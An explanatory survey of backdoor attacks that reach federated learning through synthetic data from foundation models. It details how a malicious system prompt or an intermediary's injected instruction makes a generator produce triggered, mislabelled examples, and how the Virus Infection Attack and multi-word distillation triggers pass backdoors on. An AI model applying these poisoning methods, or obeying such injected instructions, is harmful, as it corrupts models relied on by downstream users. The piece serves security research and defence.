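# Backdoor attacks through synthetic training data in federated learning

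## What is federated learning, and why does it use synthetic data?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold separately and do not want to pool. These parties, called clients, can be phones, hospitals or banks, for example. Each client trains on its own data and sends a central server only an updated model or, in some systems, a set of predictions. The server coordinates the rounds and combines what it receives. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phone keyboards and photo collections in mind, where the data is private and quite unlike the text and pictures on the public web.

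Many newer systems add a synthetic dataset, which consists of labelled examples produced by prompting a large pre-trained language or image model, called the generator. These examples can give clients a better starting model and provide a shared set of inputs for comparing models' predictions. They can also introduce a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger at will. A backdoor introduced this way can reach every client even if no client misbehaves.

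### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. The server holds a model, which for this purpose is just a long list of numbers, its parameters. At the start of a round the server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current parameters. Each of these clients runs ordinary training on its own data, usually for several passes, and returns the altered parameters. The server then takes a weighted average:

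$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the list of parameters client $k$ sends back. Clients with more data have more influence on the result.

Suppose three hospitals hold 100, 300 and 600 scans, and one model parameter starts the round at 0.50. After local training, the hospitals return values of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.60 for it. The server weights these by each hospital's share of the scans, so the new value is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.56. (A plain mean would give 0.60, because the smallest hospital would count as much as the largest.) The server does the same for every other parameter, then sends out the updated model to start the next round.

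Averaging models' parameters does not always work, because two neural networks can solve the same task with very different parameters, and the midpoint between two good solutions may be a bad one. McMahan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by training pairs of small networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaging each pair. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random parameters. When they had started from the same parameters, it made smaller errors on the full training set than either network did alone. Federated averaging relies on this second case, since all the clients in a round start from the same model. A good starting model is therefore worth some effort to obtain, and every client receives whatever it contains.

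### How clients differ

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish two settings. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other small devices, in principle up to ten billion. A typical round uses between 50 and 5,000 devices, at least 5% of which are expected to drop out, and any one device will probably take part only once. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, which are nearly always online and can take part in every round. An attacker who works through clients has to control enough of them to have an effect, which is much harder among millions of phones than among ten hospitals.

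Clients also differ in their data. If every client's dataset looks like a random draw from one common pool, the data are IID (independent and identically distributed). Real clients' data are rarely IID. One person types about football and another about chemistry, and a hospital sees the diseases of its own district. When data are non-IID, the clients' models drift apart during local training, so averaging them works less well. Researchers usually simulate this by splitting a benchmark dataset among clients according to a Dirichlet distribution, whose one parameter sets how uneven the shares are. At 100, the clients' data look alike, while smaller values make it more likely that a client holds examples of only one class. Many experiments in this field use 0.1, a difficult setting.

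A more basic obstacle arises when clients use different model architectures. The averaging formula adds up parameters in matching positions, but a ten-layer network and a four-layer network have different numbers of parameters. Even the parameters in matching positions do different jobs, so averaging them makes no sense. Li and Wang (2019) argued in *FedMD* that businesses will often be in this position. For example, medical institutions want models built to their own specifications and may refuse to disclose them, and a vendor of customer-service chatbots may have dozens of client companies, each with a distinct model. Such parties can exchange predictions instead.

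### Learning from another model's predictions

The technique for this is knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to match the outputs of one or more teacher models. A classifier produces a raw score for each class, its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with a function known as the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The $z_i$ are the logits. $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary use. Say a photograph of a wolf gets logits of 5 for "wolf", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "truck". At temperature 1 the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At temperature 2 they become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The order stays the same, but "dog" and "truck" get more of the probability.

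The teacher's probabilities for the runner-up classes give the student information that the label alone doesn't, such as that a picture labelled "wolf" looks far more like a dog than a truck. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that high probabilities for several classes suggest an image lies near the boundary between them, and that a student trained to reproduce the probabilities learns some of this. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described the standard recipe in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The teacher and student both run at the same high temperature over a shared "transfer set" of examples, and the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The student's temperature is then set back to 1.

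In federated learning, the transfer set is hard to obtain because the teacher and student must process the same examples, and the clients' own examples are private. A public dataset will work if a suitable one exists, but for many tasks none does, and a generator can create a synthetic one instead.

### Where synthetic data enters

The simplest use of synthetic data is to pretrain a model before federated training begins. In *GPT-FL* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2023), clients tell the server only the names of their classes, and an encoding can hide which client supplied which name. A language model expands each name into a fuller description, so that "airplane" becomes a large airliner in a blue sky, and the image generator Stable Diffusion produces pictures from the descriptions. The server trains a model on these pictures and sends it to the clients, who fine-tune it on their private data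 with ordinary federated averaging.

In a strongly non-IID test using the same network throughout, GPT-FL classified more test images correctly than FedAvg alone. Accuracy rose from 71.19% to 82.16% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, from 30.21% to 47.80% on the hundred-class version, CIFAR-100, and from 30.30% to 70.56% on a set of 102 kinds of flower. For images, the GPT-FL model was more accurate than standard federated training even before it had trained on any real data. For sound, it was less accurate at that stage and needed the clients' recordings to close the gap.

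Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the gain. They write the training signal from synthetic data as the signal from real data plus a bias, $\nabla f'(x) = \nabla f(x) + b(x)$, and assume that the bias is small. Pre-training then ends near a good solution for the real data, which leaves less for the federated rounds to do. They treat the synthetic images as one more random sample of the world's data, which is a fair approximation unless somebody has tampered with the generator. In their design, the clients never see the synthetic images, and the generator is an outside service reached through an API, so the server's operator need not know how it works inside.

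In FedMD the shared dataset is in everyone's hands. Each participant first trains its own model to convergence on a labelled public dataset, and then on its private data. After that the group repeats a cycle:

1. Every participant computes class scores for a batch of public examples and sends them to the server.
2. The server averages the scores, example by example, into a consensus.
3. Every participant trains its model to match the consensus, then returns to its private data for a few passes.

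Li and Wang tested this with ten participants, each using a different network, and 5,000 public images per round. Final accuracy was on average about 20% higher than the participants could reach alone, and within a few percent of what they would have reached by pooling all their private data. The public datasets were real. If a synthetic dataset replaced them, every participant would train directly on generated examples and labels.

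A third arrangement moves the distillation to the server. *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (Lin, Kong and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called FedDF, in which the server averages the client models as usual and then trains the resulting model further. The server runs a batch of unlabelled images through all the client models, averages their logits, and trains its own model to closely match the resulting probabilities. If the clients use several architectures, the server keeps one model for each and trains them all on the averaged logits of every client. The images can come from a different subject area or from a generator, and the paper tested BigGAN, an older image generator. In one non-IID test on CIFAR-10, with 40% of the clients active per round, FedDF reached 75% accuracy in about 39 rounds of communication, compared with about 325 for FedAvg.

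A system can use one synthetic dataset for several of these jobs. In *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, Li, Wu and Wang (2024) test the synthetic-data backdoor on such a system. The server generates 10,000 examples per task, using GPT-4 for text or DALL-E for images. It trains the starting models on these examples and reuses them for distillation in every later round.

### Training in a single round

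One-shot federated learning relies even more on generated data. Ordinary federated learning sends models back and forth for hundreds or thousands of rounds, which uses bandwidth and gives an eavesdropper many chances to intercept them. In a one-shot method, each client uploads only once. *Towards One-shot Federated Learning* (Amato, Qiu et al., 2025), a survey of 79 papers, reports that publications on the idea increased sharply in 2023 and 2024. In most existing methods for merging the uploaded models, the server first synthesises examples that the clients' models collectively classify as intended, then uses them to distil those models into one. Accuracy tends to fall when the clients' data differ greatly.

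With diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from a random pattern step by step, a client's single upload no longer has to contain a model. The client can send a short description of its data, which the server's diffusion model uses to generate synthetic images. In *FedDEO* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024), the description is a vector for each class, which the client tunes until it guides the diffusion model well on the client's own images. The upload is small, but the tuning takes a lot of computation because the client has to run the diffusion model itself.

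*Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning* (Tong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method, FedDoG, that removes that burden. The client passes its images once through CLIP, a ready-made network that turns pictures and texts into comparable vectors. The client then averages the vectors and uploads the direction of the average, along with one number that measures how tightly the vectors cluster. The server guides its diffusion model with a text prompt that names the class and with the client's vector, which conveys the look of that client's data. The tighter the cluster, the more strongly the vector steers the image. A filter then discards any picture that CLIP would assign to the wrong class or classify without confidence. The server trains the global classifier on the remaining pictures.

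Tong and colleagues tested this on collections that mix photographs with paintings, sketches and other styles, giving each client one style. On DomainNet, the largest collection, FedDoG reached 58.13% accuracy and a variant that uses class labels reached 59.70%, compared with 54.70% for the best competitor. Client computation took 1.9 seconds, compared with 2,573 for FedDEO. However, for plain photographs in the PACS collection, generic pictures made from class names alone trained a better classifier than FedDoG did (95.83% against 87.05%), presumably because a diffusion model can already generate realistic photographs. For the crude doodles in DomainNet, generic pictures led to 6.48% accuracy, compared with 33.40% for FedDoG.

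For security, the important difference is how each method uses real data. In GPT-FL, clients train the model further on real examples, which might weaken a backdoor. In FedDoG, the final classifier starts from general-purpose weights and trains only on generated images, with no later round on clean data.

### Synthetic text in a deployed keyboard

These are all research systems evaluated on benchmarks. The best-documented use in a product is Gboard, Google's mobile keyboard, which uses small language models for next-word prediction and other tasks. Google first pre-trains each model on its own servers, then fine-tunes it across users' phones by federated learning with differential privacy, which limits each user's influence and adds noise so that the model does not memorise anyone's typing. For pre-training, Google at first used C4, a large collection of public web text. *Federated Learning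 of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reported that this reduced the number of federated rounds needed by roughly 1,000.

In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) then replaced the plain web text with something closer to what people type on phones. They used a large language model, PaLM 2-S, to select 136 GB of web passages on topics that people might discuss on their phones. They added 29 GB of chat that the model had produced, 19 GB of it from invented scenarios and 10 GB by rewriting web articles as conversations. The model therefore wrote only about a sixth of the corpus and selected the rest, although reports of this work refer to synthetic data.

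Before any phone had contributed to training, the new corpus raised next-word accuracy on real typing from 11.8% to 14.5% in the United States and from 4.4% to 5.3% in India, relative gains of 22.8% and 19.0%. During the federated stage, the American model reached 17% accuracy after about 600 rounds instead of 1,100. The differences were small in live tests with users. People in the United States typed 0.11% faster and corrected 0.64% fewer of their words, and the gains in India were smaller.

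In *Synthetic and federated*, a July 2025 post on Google's research blog, Xu and Zhang (2025) list pre-training on synthetic data among the advances Gboard has adopted. They write that all Gboard production models trained on user data now use federated learning with differential privacy. They do not specify which production models were pre-trained on synthetic text, or how much of it they used. They note that staff can inspect synthetic data before training and describe automatic checks for personal information, but they do not discuss poisoning. Google used its own generator and prompts, which probably gives outsiders fewer opportunities to poison the data than a bought-in service would, though most of the words came from web pages, which anyone can write.

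Google fine-tunes the model for another Gboard feature, the proofreading tool, on its own servers. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes generating about 1.2 million pairs of faulty and corrected sentences for this tool and reports improvements of 2.47% to 7.18% on key measures in live tests. Federated learning produces only a small auxiliary model, which scores how closely each synthetic sentence resembles real typing. A backdoor in this dataset could reach users through the finished tool, but it would not spread through federated training.

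It is unclear how common Gboard's arrangement is elsewhere. In 2019, Avent and colleagues listed several other adopters of federated learning, including Apple, which used it for its keyboard and the "Hey Siri" voice trigger. But a company can use federated learning without synthetic data.

### Backdoors and how to measure them

Some poisoning attacks aim only to make a model worse. *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (Yu, Zhu and Hu, 2024), for example, describes an attack that scrambles the predictions clients exchange so that accuracy collapses. An operator who watches accuracy will notice the attack. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model then gives the answer the attacker has chosen, called the target class.

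A classifier for road scenes might have a small yellow square as its trigger and "truck" as its target class. It labels a photograph of a bicycle correctly, but labels the same photograph "truck" if someone pastes the square into a corner. Text classifiers can have backdoors too. One that sorts news items into world affairs, sport, business and technology might have an out-of-place word as its trigger and "sport" as its target class. It puts a report on a bank failure under business, but under sport if the word is added at the end.

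Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test examples that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test examples that it assigns to the target class. If the test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them trucks, and the model labels 8,800 correctly, its clean accuracy is 88%. If the yellow square is then added to the 9,000 images that do not show trucks, and the model labels 8,100 of them as trucks, the ASR is 90%. The ASR excludes the real trucks because "truck" is the correct label for them with or without a backdoor. An attacker wants a high ASR and a clean accuracy close to that of a model without a backdoor, so that routine testing does not reveal the attack.

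A model without a backdoor can still have an ASR above zero, because some of its ordinary mistakes land on the target class. In CIFAR-10 tests without an attack, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 3.87% with IID data across many devices, and 11.25% with non-IID data across a few organisations. An attack should therefore be judged by how much it raises the ASR above the rate measured without an attack.

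## How does a tampered instruction put triggers into a synthetic dataset?

An attacker who can add text to a generator's instructions can make it produce poisoned examples without retraining it or tampering with any client. Xi Li, Chen Wu, Jiaqi Wang and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University developed this attack in three papers. *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a NeurIPS workshop paper, introduced it in a system where the server uses the poisoned data only to pre-train the starting model. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2023), published at the PAKDD conference in 2024, then applied it to FedMD, where the clients themselves train on the shared dataset. *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* attacked a system that uses the dataset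 for both pre-training and distillation. Wu, Li and Wang first released that paper in 2024 as *Vulnerabilities of Foundation Model Integrated Federated Learning Under Adversarial Threats* and presented it under the new title at the IJCNN conference in 2025.

### Who could tamper with the instruction

A language model usually receives a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's request and that the user may never see. In the workshop and PAKDD papers, the server's operator obtains a language model from an open-source platform with a malicious system prompt already in place. The attacker has nothing more to do, because the same instructions apply to every later request for training data.

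One gap in this threat model is that a system prompt is separate from the model's weights, so an operator who downloads only the weights will write a new one. The attack therefore needs a packaged copy of the model that comes with default instructions, and an operator who does not read them. Such packages exist, but the experiments did not use one. The generators were GPT-4 and DALL-E, neither of which is open source, and the researchers entered the malicious system prompt into GPT-4 themselves. The experiments tested what a model does under such a prompt, but not how often a real server would end up with one.

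The 2024 version of the third paper has the same threat model. In the IJCNN version, the attacker is instead an outsider who can access the server's queries and inserts a poisoned instruction into them. *Securing Federated Learning Against Novel and Classic Backdoor Threats During Foundation Model Integration* (Bi and Li, 2024) describes who this outsider might be. Organisations that want better output from a commercial model may hire another company to connect them to the model's API or improve their prompts. That company handles the queries and could add a paragraph to them. It has no access to the clients' data or training, but the attack doesn't require it.

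The outsider threat model fits the experiments better because GPT-4 is available only as a service, and a middleman could plausibly sit between it and the server. It also fits GPT-FL, whose generator is an outside service. In both threat models, the attacker leaves the generator's weights unchanged, unlike in attacks that tamper with the generator itself.

### How the generator picks up the rule

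The attack relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If a prompt contains three English sentences with their French translations, followed by a fourth English sentence, the model will probably continue with a French translation of the fourth. The model's weights do not change, so the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

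In-context learning also works for false rules. Li and colleagues illustrate this in the workshop paper by using GPT-4 to classify film reviews. The system prompt contains a rule that reviews with the token "cf" are negative, along with two examples. The first is a favourable review labelled "positive", and the second is the same review with "cf" added at the end, labelled "negative". GPT-4 then classifies a new enthusiastic review as positive, but as negative when "cf" is added at the end.

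All three papers write the contents of the malicious prompt as a set:

$$\mathcal{C} = \{\, I,\; s(x_1, y_1), \dots, s(x_m, y_m),\; s(B(x_1, \Delta), t), \dots, s(B(x_n, \Delta), t) \,\}$$

The written instruction is $I$, and $s(x, y)$ is an example $x$ with its label $y$, expressed in ordinary language. The operation $B$ inserts the trigger $\Delta$, and $t$ is the target class. The set contains $m$ normal examples with correct labels and $n$ triggered examples labeled $t$.

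To poison a dataset, the attacker applies the same technique to writing examples instead of classifying them. If $u_1, \dots, u_{T-1}$ are the tokens so far, including the server's request, the next one is

$$u_T = \arg\max_{u}\, F(u \mid u_1, \dots, u_{T-1}, \mathcal{C})$$

where $F$ is the language model's score for each possible token. (In practice a model often samples from the high-scoring tokens instead of always taking the top one.) The server's operator controls the request, but $\mathcal{C}$ influences every token of the answer. The request itself can be harmless. For the film reviews, the researchers asked GPT-4 for 50 labelled reviews in a fixed format. At that batch size, 10,000 reviews take 200 requests, and the attacker needs to write only one system prompt to affect them all.

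The tampered instruction specifies the task, the trigger, and where the trigger goes. It also sets which classes may receive the trigger, what share of examples to alter, and which label the altered examples should carry. The attacker can write it without specialist knowledge of federated learning and without knowing how many clients there are or what models they use.

Images take an extra step, because the language model cannot draw them:

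1. The server asks the language model for short descriptions of pictures, each with a label.
2. Most of the descriptions are ordinary, such as a happy dog in a park with the label "dog". Some mention the trigger as well and carry the target label.
3. The server passes the descriptions to an image generator, which draws what they describe.
4. The server stores each picture with the label that the language model supplied.

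The image generator behaves correctly throughout. The error lies in the pairing of picture and label, which the language model made in step 2.

A server could choose the labels itself, as in GPT-FL, and ask the language model only for descriptions. That would not necessarily stop the attack, since a compromised model could return a description of a dog and a tennis ball for the class name "cat". The server would then label the resulting picture "cat". The three papers do not test this variant separately.

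### What the poisoned dataset contains

Wu and colleagues define the result as the union of two sets of labelled examples:

$$D_{\text{syn}} = \{(x_n, y_n)\}_{n=1}^{N} \cup \{(B(x_m, \Delta), t)\}_{m=1}^{M}$$

The first set holds $N$ clean examples with their proper labels. The second holds $M$ examples from classes other than $t$ that contain the trigger and are labeled $t$. A model trained on both sets learns the ordinary task from the first and learns from the second to predict $t$ when the trigger is present.

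In the reported CIFAR-10 settings, the synthetic dataset has 10,000 images, with 1,000 in each of ten classes. The target is class 0, "airplane". The poisoning rate is 20% within each of the other nine classes, which gives 200 triggered images per class and 1,800 in all, so $M$ is 1,800 and $N$ is 8,200.

All 1,800 triggered images are labelled "airplane", as are the 1,000 images that actually show airplanes. About 64% of the 2,800 images with that label therefore show something else, with 200 from each of the other nine classes, such as cars, birds and cats. Each of the other nine labels keeps only 800 images. The papers do not report these totals, which follow from their settings if the classes were equal in size before the relabelling.

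A poisoning rate of 20% can sound moderate, but what it does to the target class depends heavily on the number of classes. If there are $K$ classes of equal size and the rate is $r$, the share of wrong labels within the target class is

$$\frac{r(K-1)}{1 + r(K-1)}$$

The same calculation works for the other datasets in these papers. SST-2 contains positive and negative sentences from film reviews, and AG-News contains news items on four topics. Each synthetic version has 10,000 examples, and the rate below is again 20% of each non-target class.

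| Dataset | Classes | Examples per class | Triggered examples | Examples with the target label | Share of those with a wrong label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | 2 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 17% |
| AG-News | 4 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 2,800 | 64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 1,980 | 2,080 | 95% |

In the CIFAR-100 case, the target class is "apple", but only 100 of its 2,080 pictures would show apples. Anyone who opened that folder would notice immediately, and a count of the labels would show that this class is about 26 times as large as each of the others. The main experiments therefore assume that the server generates a dataset and trains on it without checking it. That may be realistic for an automated pipeline, but there would be many mislabeled pictures that a filter could catch.

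A more careful attacker would poison fewer images. The PAKDD paper also tests a rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, and the IJCNN paper tests rates as low as 1%. A 5% rate would produce 450 triggered images, or 31% of the target class. A 1% rate would produce 90, or 8% of the class, which a person skimming the images might miss. For a server that inspects its data, the attack's success at low rates therefore matters more than the headline results at 20%.

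The number of triggered texts the generator produced in the workshop experiments is also uncertain. Li and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 20%, but the prompts in their appendix specify a triggered share of 0.1. Part of the difference may come from counting triggered texts as a share of non-target examples rather than of all examples. In the film review prompt's example, 10 of 100 reviews are triggered, all of them originally positive, and the other 90 are split evenly between positive and negative. The triggered reviews are therefore 10 of the 55 positive ones, or 18%. For news, the same calculation gives only about 13%.

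Language models also don't reliably keep to an exact proportion, so the actual rate could differ from either figure. The paper reports the intended rate but not how many triggered texts GPT-4 returned. This matters little for the claim that the attack can work, but more for any claim about how much poisoned data it needs.

### Words, a tennis ball and a white square

The papers use four triggers, and an instruction to a language model can produce some of them much more easily than others.

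For film reviews, the trigger is the token "cf" at the end of the text. The token is rare in ordinary reviews, so clean examples seldom contradict the false rule, and normal users seldom set off the backdoor by accident. However, it looks like a typing error to anyone who reads the data. For news, the trigger is a neutral sentence about having watched a 3D film. In one of the workshop paper's samples, this sentence follows an item about a service that looks up who owns a website. It is grammatical and contains no strange tokens, and only its irrelevance to the rest of the item makes it noticeable.

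With both text triggers, the model that receives the instruction also writes the training example, so nobody has to add the trigger separately. The text experiments are therefore the clearest evidence that one tampered instruction is enough to poison a dataset. An attacker could also use these triggers easily once the classifier is deployed, since anyone who can submit a review or a news item can include a few extra words.

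For images, the workshop paper uses a tennis ball as the trigger. It labels pictures of a dog playing with the ball "cat" and leaves the other classes unchanged. Li and colleagues call this trigger "scene-plausible", because a ball looks natural in a picture of a dog. An image generator can draw one from a text prompt. If each class had 1,000 pictures and 20% of the dog pictures contained the trigger, the "cat" class would have 1,200 images, of which 200, or 17%, would be wrong, making it far less conspicuous than the "airplane" class above.

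The ball would also be practical for the attacker later, who could put a real one in front of a camera without altering a digital file. But some ordinary photographs show dogs with tennis balls, and these could set off the backdoor and draw attention to it. Clients may also hold correctly labelled photographs of dogs with balls, and training on these would work against the false rule. In the experiments, the tennis ball was less effective than the text triggers. Li and colleagues attribute this to using a single source class, which gives the model a narrower association to learn than relabelling many classes would.

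The PAKDD paper replaces the ball with a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner of the image, and relabels triggered images from all nine other classes. This follows BadNets, an older and widely used backdoor attack on image classifiers. Wu and colleagues and Bi and Li also name BadNets as the attack for their image experiments.

A CIFAR-10 image measures 32 by 32 pixels, so the square covers nine of its 1,024 pixels. A text prompt is a poor way to add it. An image generator can draw a white square in the corner on request, but the square's size, position and shade will vary from picture to picture. DALL-E also produces much larger images than CIFAR-10's, and shrinking them would blur the square's edges unless they lined up exactly with the new pixels. The standard attack uses an identical patch every time, which is one reason models learn it readily.

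Li and colleagues describe the square but not how it got into DALL-E's pictures. Their method for images, in which the language model writes descriptions for the image generator, uses the tennis ball as its example. Wu and colleagues, and Bi and Li, identify the attack by name but do not explain how they inserted the patch either. The code that Li and colleagues link to in a later copy of the PAKDD paper could settle this. The researchers most likely pasted the square into finished images with a few lines of ordinary image-processing code, as is usual in backdoor research.

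If so, the white-square experiments, which account for most of the image results in this line of work, start from a dataset that someone has already poisoned by other means. They are still good evidence of how such a dataset affects the models in a federated system, but they don't show that a tampered instruction could have created it. The tennis ball is the only image trigger tested that a text prompt could plausibly produce, and it appears in one early paper with one pair of classes.

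### Could the attacker simply edit the dataset?

An attacker needs access to the pictures to paste in a square. With that access, the attacker might not need a malicious instruction, depending on what else they can access.

An attacker who publishes a language model with a malicious system prompt has no further contact with the server and cannot see or edit the synthetic dataset, so the instruction is the only way to insert triggers. The same is true of a consultant who supplies prompt templates for the server's operator to run. Both depend on the generator to follow the instruction, and they can use only triggers that it can produce. The published tests used GPT-4 as the generator, and a newer model might follow the instruction more exactly or refuse to mislabel data.

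If a company that passes queries to the generator also relays the answers, it could alter them directly. A short program could add a word to exactly 20% of the reviews and change their labels, or paste an identical square into every chosen image. This would be more precise than asking a language model to do it, would work with any generator, and would leave no suspicious text in the generator's records. For a company that passes on queries, tampering with the instruction is therefore the worse method, except perhaps when the generator sends its answers straight to the server.

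An employee or intruder who can write to the server's storage can also add triggers to the dataset directly. This is ordinary data poisoning, which works whether or not a foundation model generated the data. Tampering with the instruction lets people without such access poison the dataset too. The dataset's effect on training depends on its examples and labels, regardless of how they got there.

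## Can a tampered generator pass on a backdoor when the prompts are clean?

An operator who downloads only a generator's weights and writes every prompt in-house is safe from tampered prompts. The weights can still carry a backdoor if someone altered them or poisoned the generator's training data, and anyone can upload such a model to a model-sharing platform. The backdoor threatens the synthetic dataset only if the generator inserts it when no prompt mentions it.

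Researchers have tested this outside federated learning. They trained one downstream model on data or predictions from a tampered model, with no clients or averaging. This setup corresponds to a single step of a federated system, in which the server trains the starting model on synthetic data. The experiments don't show how later rounds would affect that model.

### Why ordinary poison rarely reaches the synthetic data

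A backdoor in a language model normally links a trigger in the prompt to a behavior in the answer. For example, the model might refuse any request that contains a certain odd word. To pass this backdoor on, the model would have to write the odd word in the training examples it generates for the next model, which it is unlikely to do when its prompts are clean.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, measured how rarely a poisoned generator produces poisoned content when the prompts are clean. They poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning data of Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and then asked the poisoned models clean questions. They call the share of answers that contained the poisoned content the infection rate. The attack success rate (ASR) here instead measures how often the generator misbehaves when a prompt contains the trigger or raises the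 poisoned topic.

A backdoor can have a high ASR but a very low infection rate. One BadNets-style backdoor that made the model refuse requests had an ASR of 100% and an infection rate of 0.02%. Liang and colleagues put the infection rate of ordinary attacks generally below 0.1%, though their detailed results include several higher values, mostly between 0.1% and 0.5%, with a maximum of 1.10%.

A model with a planted bias against a politician shows it when someone asks about that politician, and hardly anyone does. Liang and colleagues checked over 4.3 million queries in three public collections. In a general-purpose collection of 939,343 queries, 0.09% were relevant to one kind of poisoned content and 0.24% to another. The share was 0.23% in a collection of 160,800 queries used for alignment training, and 0.00% in a collection of 3,201,061 reasoning problems. A server that drew 10,000 queries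 from the general-purpose collection would get about 24 relevant to the more common topic. Poisoning the generator more heavily wouldn't help the attacker much, since the attacker doesn't control the queries.

This protection depends on the queries being broad, and a federated server's queries often aren't. A server that needs 10,000 film reviews sends only requests about films. The odds that Liang and colleagues describe apply to an attacker who poisons a general-purpose model without knowing its future users, but an attacker who publishes a generator for film reviews or chest X-rays already knows what nearly every query will be about. Liang and colleagues did not test such narrow generators, so their figure of 0.1% is weak evidence about them.

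### Hiding the payload in ordinary answers

The same paper introduces a way around the problem, the Virus Infection Attack. Ordinary poisoning adds separate bad examples to the generator's training data. Liang and colleagues instead insert the poisoned content, which they call the payload, into good answers to unrelated questions. In one of their examples, an itinerary for a virtual tour of Africa contains a sentence disparaging an American politician. A model trained on many such answers learns that the sentence can appear anywhere and reproduces it in reply to clean questions. To spread a backdoor this way, they first combine the trigger and the unwanted response in a piece of text that links them.

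A payload spreads best after a common phrase that many different words could follow, because no single continuation is especially likely there. The text around the payload also matters, since the model has to be able to resume the original answer afterwards. Liang and colleagues surrounded the payload with linking sentences written by a language model, which made it less conspicuous but also less infectious. For one planted falsehood about the value of the mathematical constant *e*, the infection rate fell from 57.48% to 14.48%.

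The table shows how much difference embedding makes for BadNets, the simplest of the five backdoor methods tested. Each cell gives the generator's ASR, followed by the infection rate of its synthetic data.

| Behaviour planted | Ordinary poisoning | Embedded in ordinary answers | Half ordinary, half embedded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answering harmful requests | 85.86% / 0.05% | 89.90% / 64.53% | 77.40% / 46.37% |
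| Negative replies | 99.50% / 0.15% | 56.57% / 52.97% | 100.00% / 70.82% |
| Refusing requests | 100.00% / 0.02% | 58.29% / 56.92% | 100.00% / 78.72% |

Across all five methods, embedding produced infection rates between 22% and 67%, although only 2% of the generator's training examples contained the payload. For biased statements and false facts without a trigger, the most infectious version had infection rates between 62% and 88%. The backdoor in the generator itself was usually weaker as a result. Mixing both kinds of poison restored the generator's attack success rate (ASR) in most cases, but Liang and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee a high ASR downstream.

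These percentages describe the generator and its output, and there is less evidence about models trained on that output. In an appendix, Liang and colleagues report training a series of five models, each on synthetic data from the one before. The ASR of ordinary poisoning fell sharply after the first model, while the ASR of the embedded version held steady and sometimes rose. They also drew their clean test queries from different parts of the same collections as the generator's training data. The inserted sentences could therefore reappear in contexts similar to those in the training data, and a server with its own style of prompt might get fewer of them.

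These experiments do not address a further difficulty for an attacker whose target is a classifier. A classifier learns a backdoor only if the trigger occurs mainly alongside the target label. If the trigger were spread evenly over positive and negative reviews, a sentiment classifier would learn almost no link between it and either label, however high the infection rate. The generator would have to insert the trigger mainly in reviews with the target label.

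### Backdoors that survive distillation

A downstream model can also learn from a tampered model's probabilities. In knowledge distillation between language models, the student sees the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which is much more information than the finished text contains. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) asked whether a backdoor passes to the student when the distillation prompts are clean.

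Researchers took six existing backdoored versions of Llama 2, all of which answered harmful questions when a trigger was present, and distilled each into a clean Llama 2 model using Alpaca, a popular public set of instructions. They then tested teachers and students on 300 harmful questions. The teachers' attack success rates ranged from 10.3% to 93.3%. No student exceeded 5.7%, and for half the attacks the trigger did not make the student more likely to comply.

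Five of the six teachers had rather weak backdoors, with an ASR below 37%, which left less to transfer. The sixth is more convincing because the ASR was 93.3% in the teacher and 2.0% in the student. De Muri and colleagues attribute the failures to the choice of trigger. Attackers normally pick rare tokens, and these appeared in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, so the students were almost never trained on the changes they caused in the teacher's probabilities.

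De Muri and colleagues then built triggers from several common words that seldom occur together. The teacher misbehaves only when all of them are present, so its answers to clean questions look normal. But even one of the words shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the forbidden behaviour. The shift is too small to change the answer, yet a student that matches the probabilities over thousands of examples learns it. At test time the attacker supplies all the words together, and the small shifts combine to produce the forbidden behaviour.

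To check this explanation, the researchers removed every Alpaca instruction that contained any of the trigger words, then put the instructions back in stages. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they restored more instructions. Most of the effect came from instructions that contained exactly one of the words. Single-word triggers transferred poorly.

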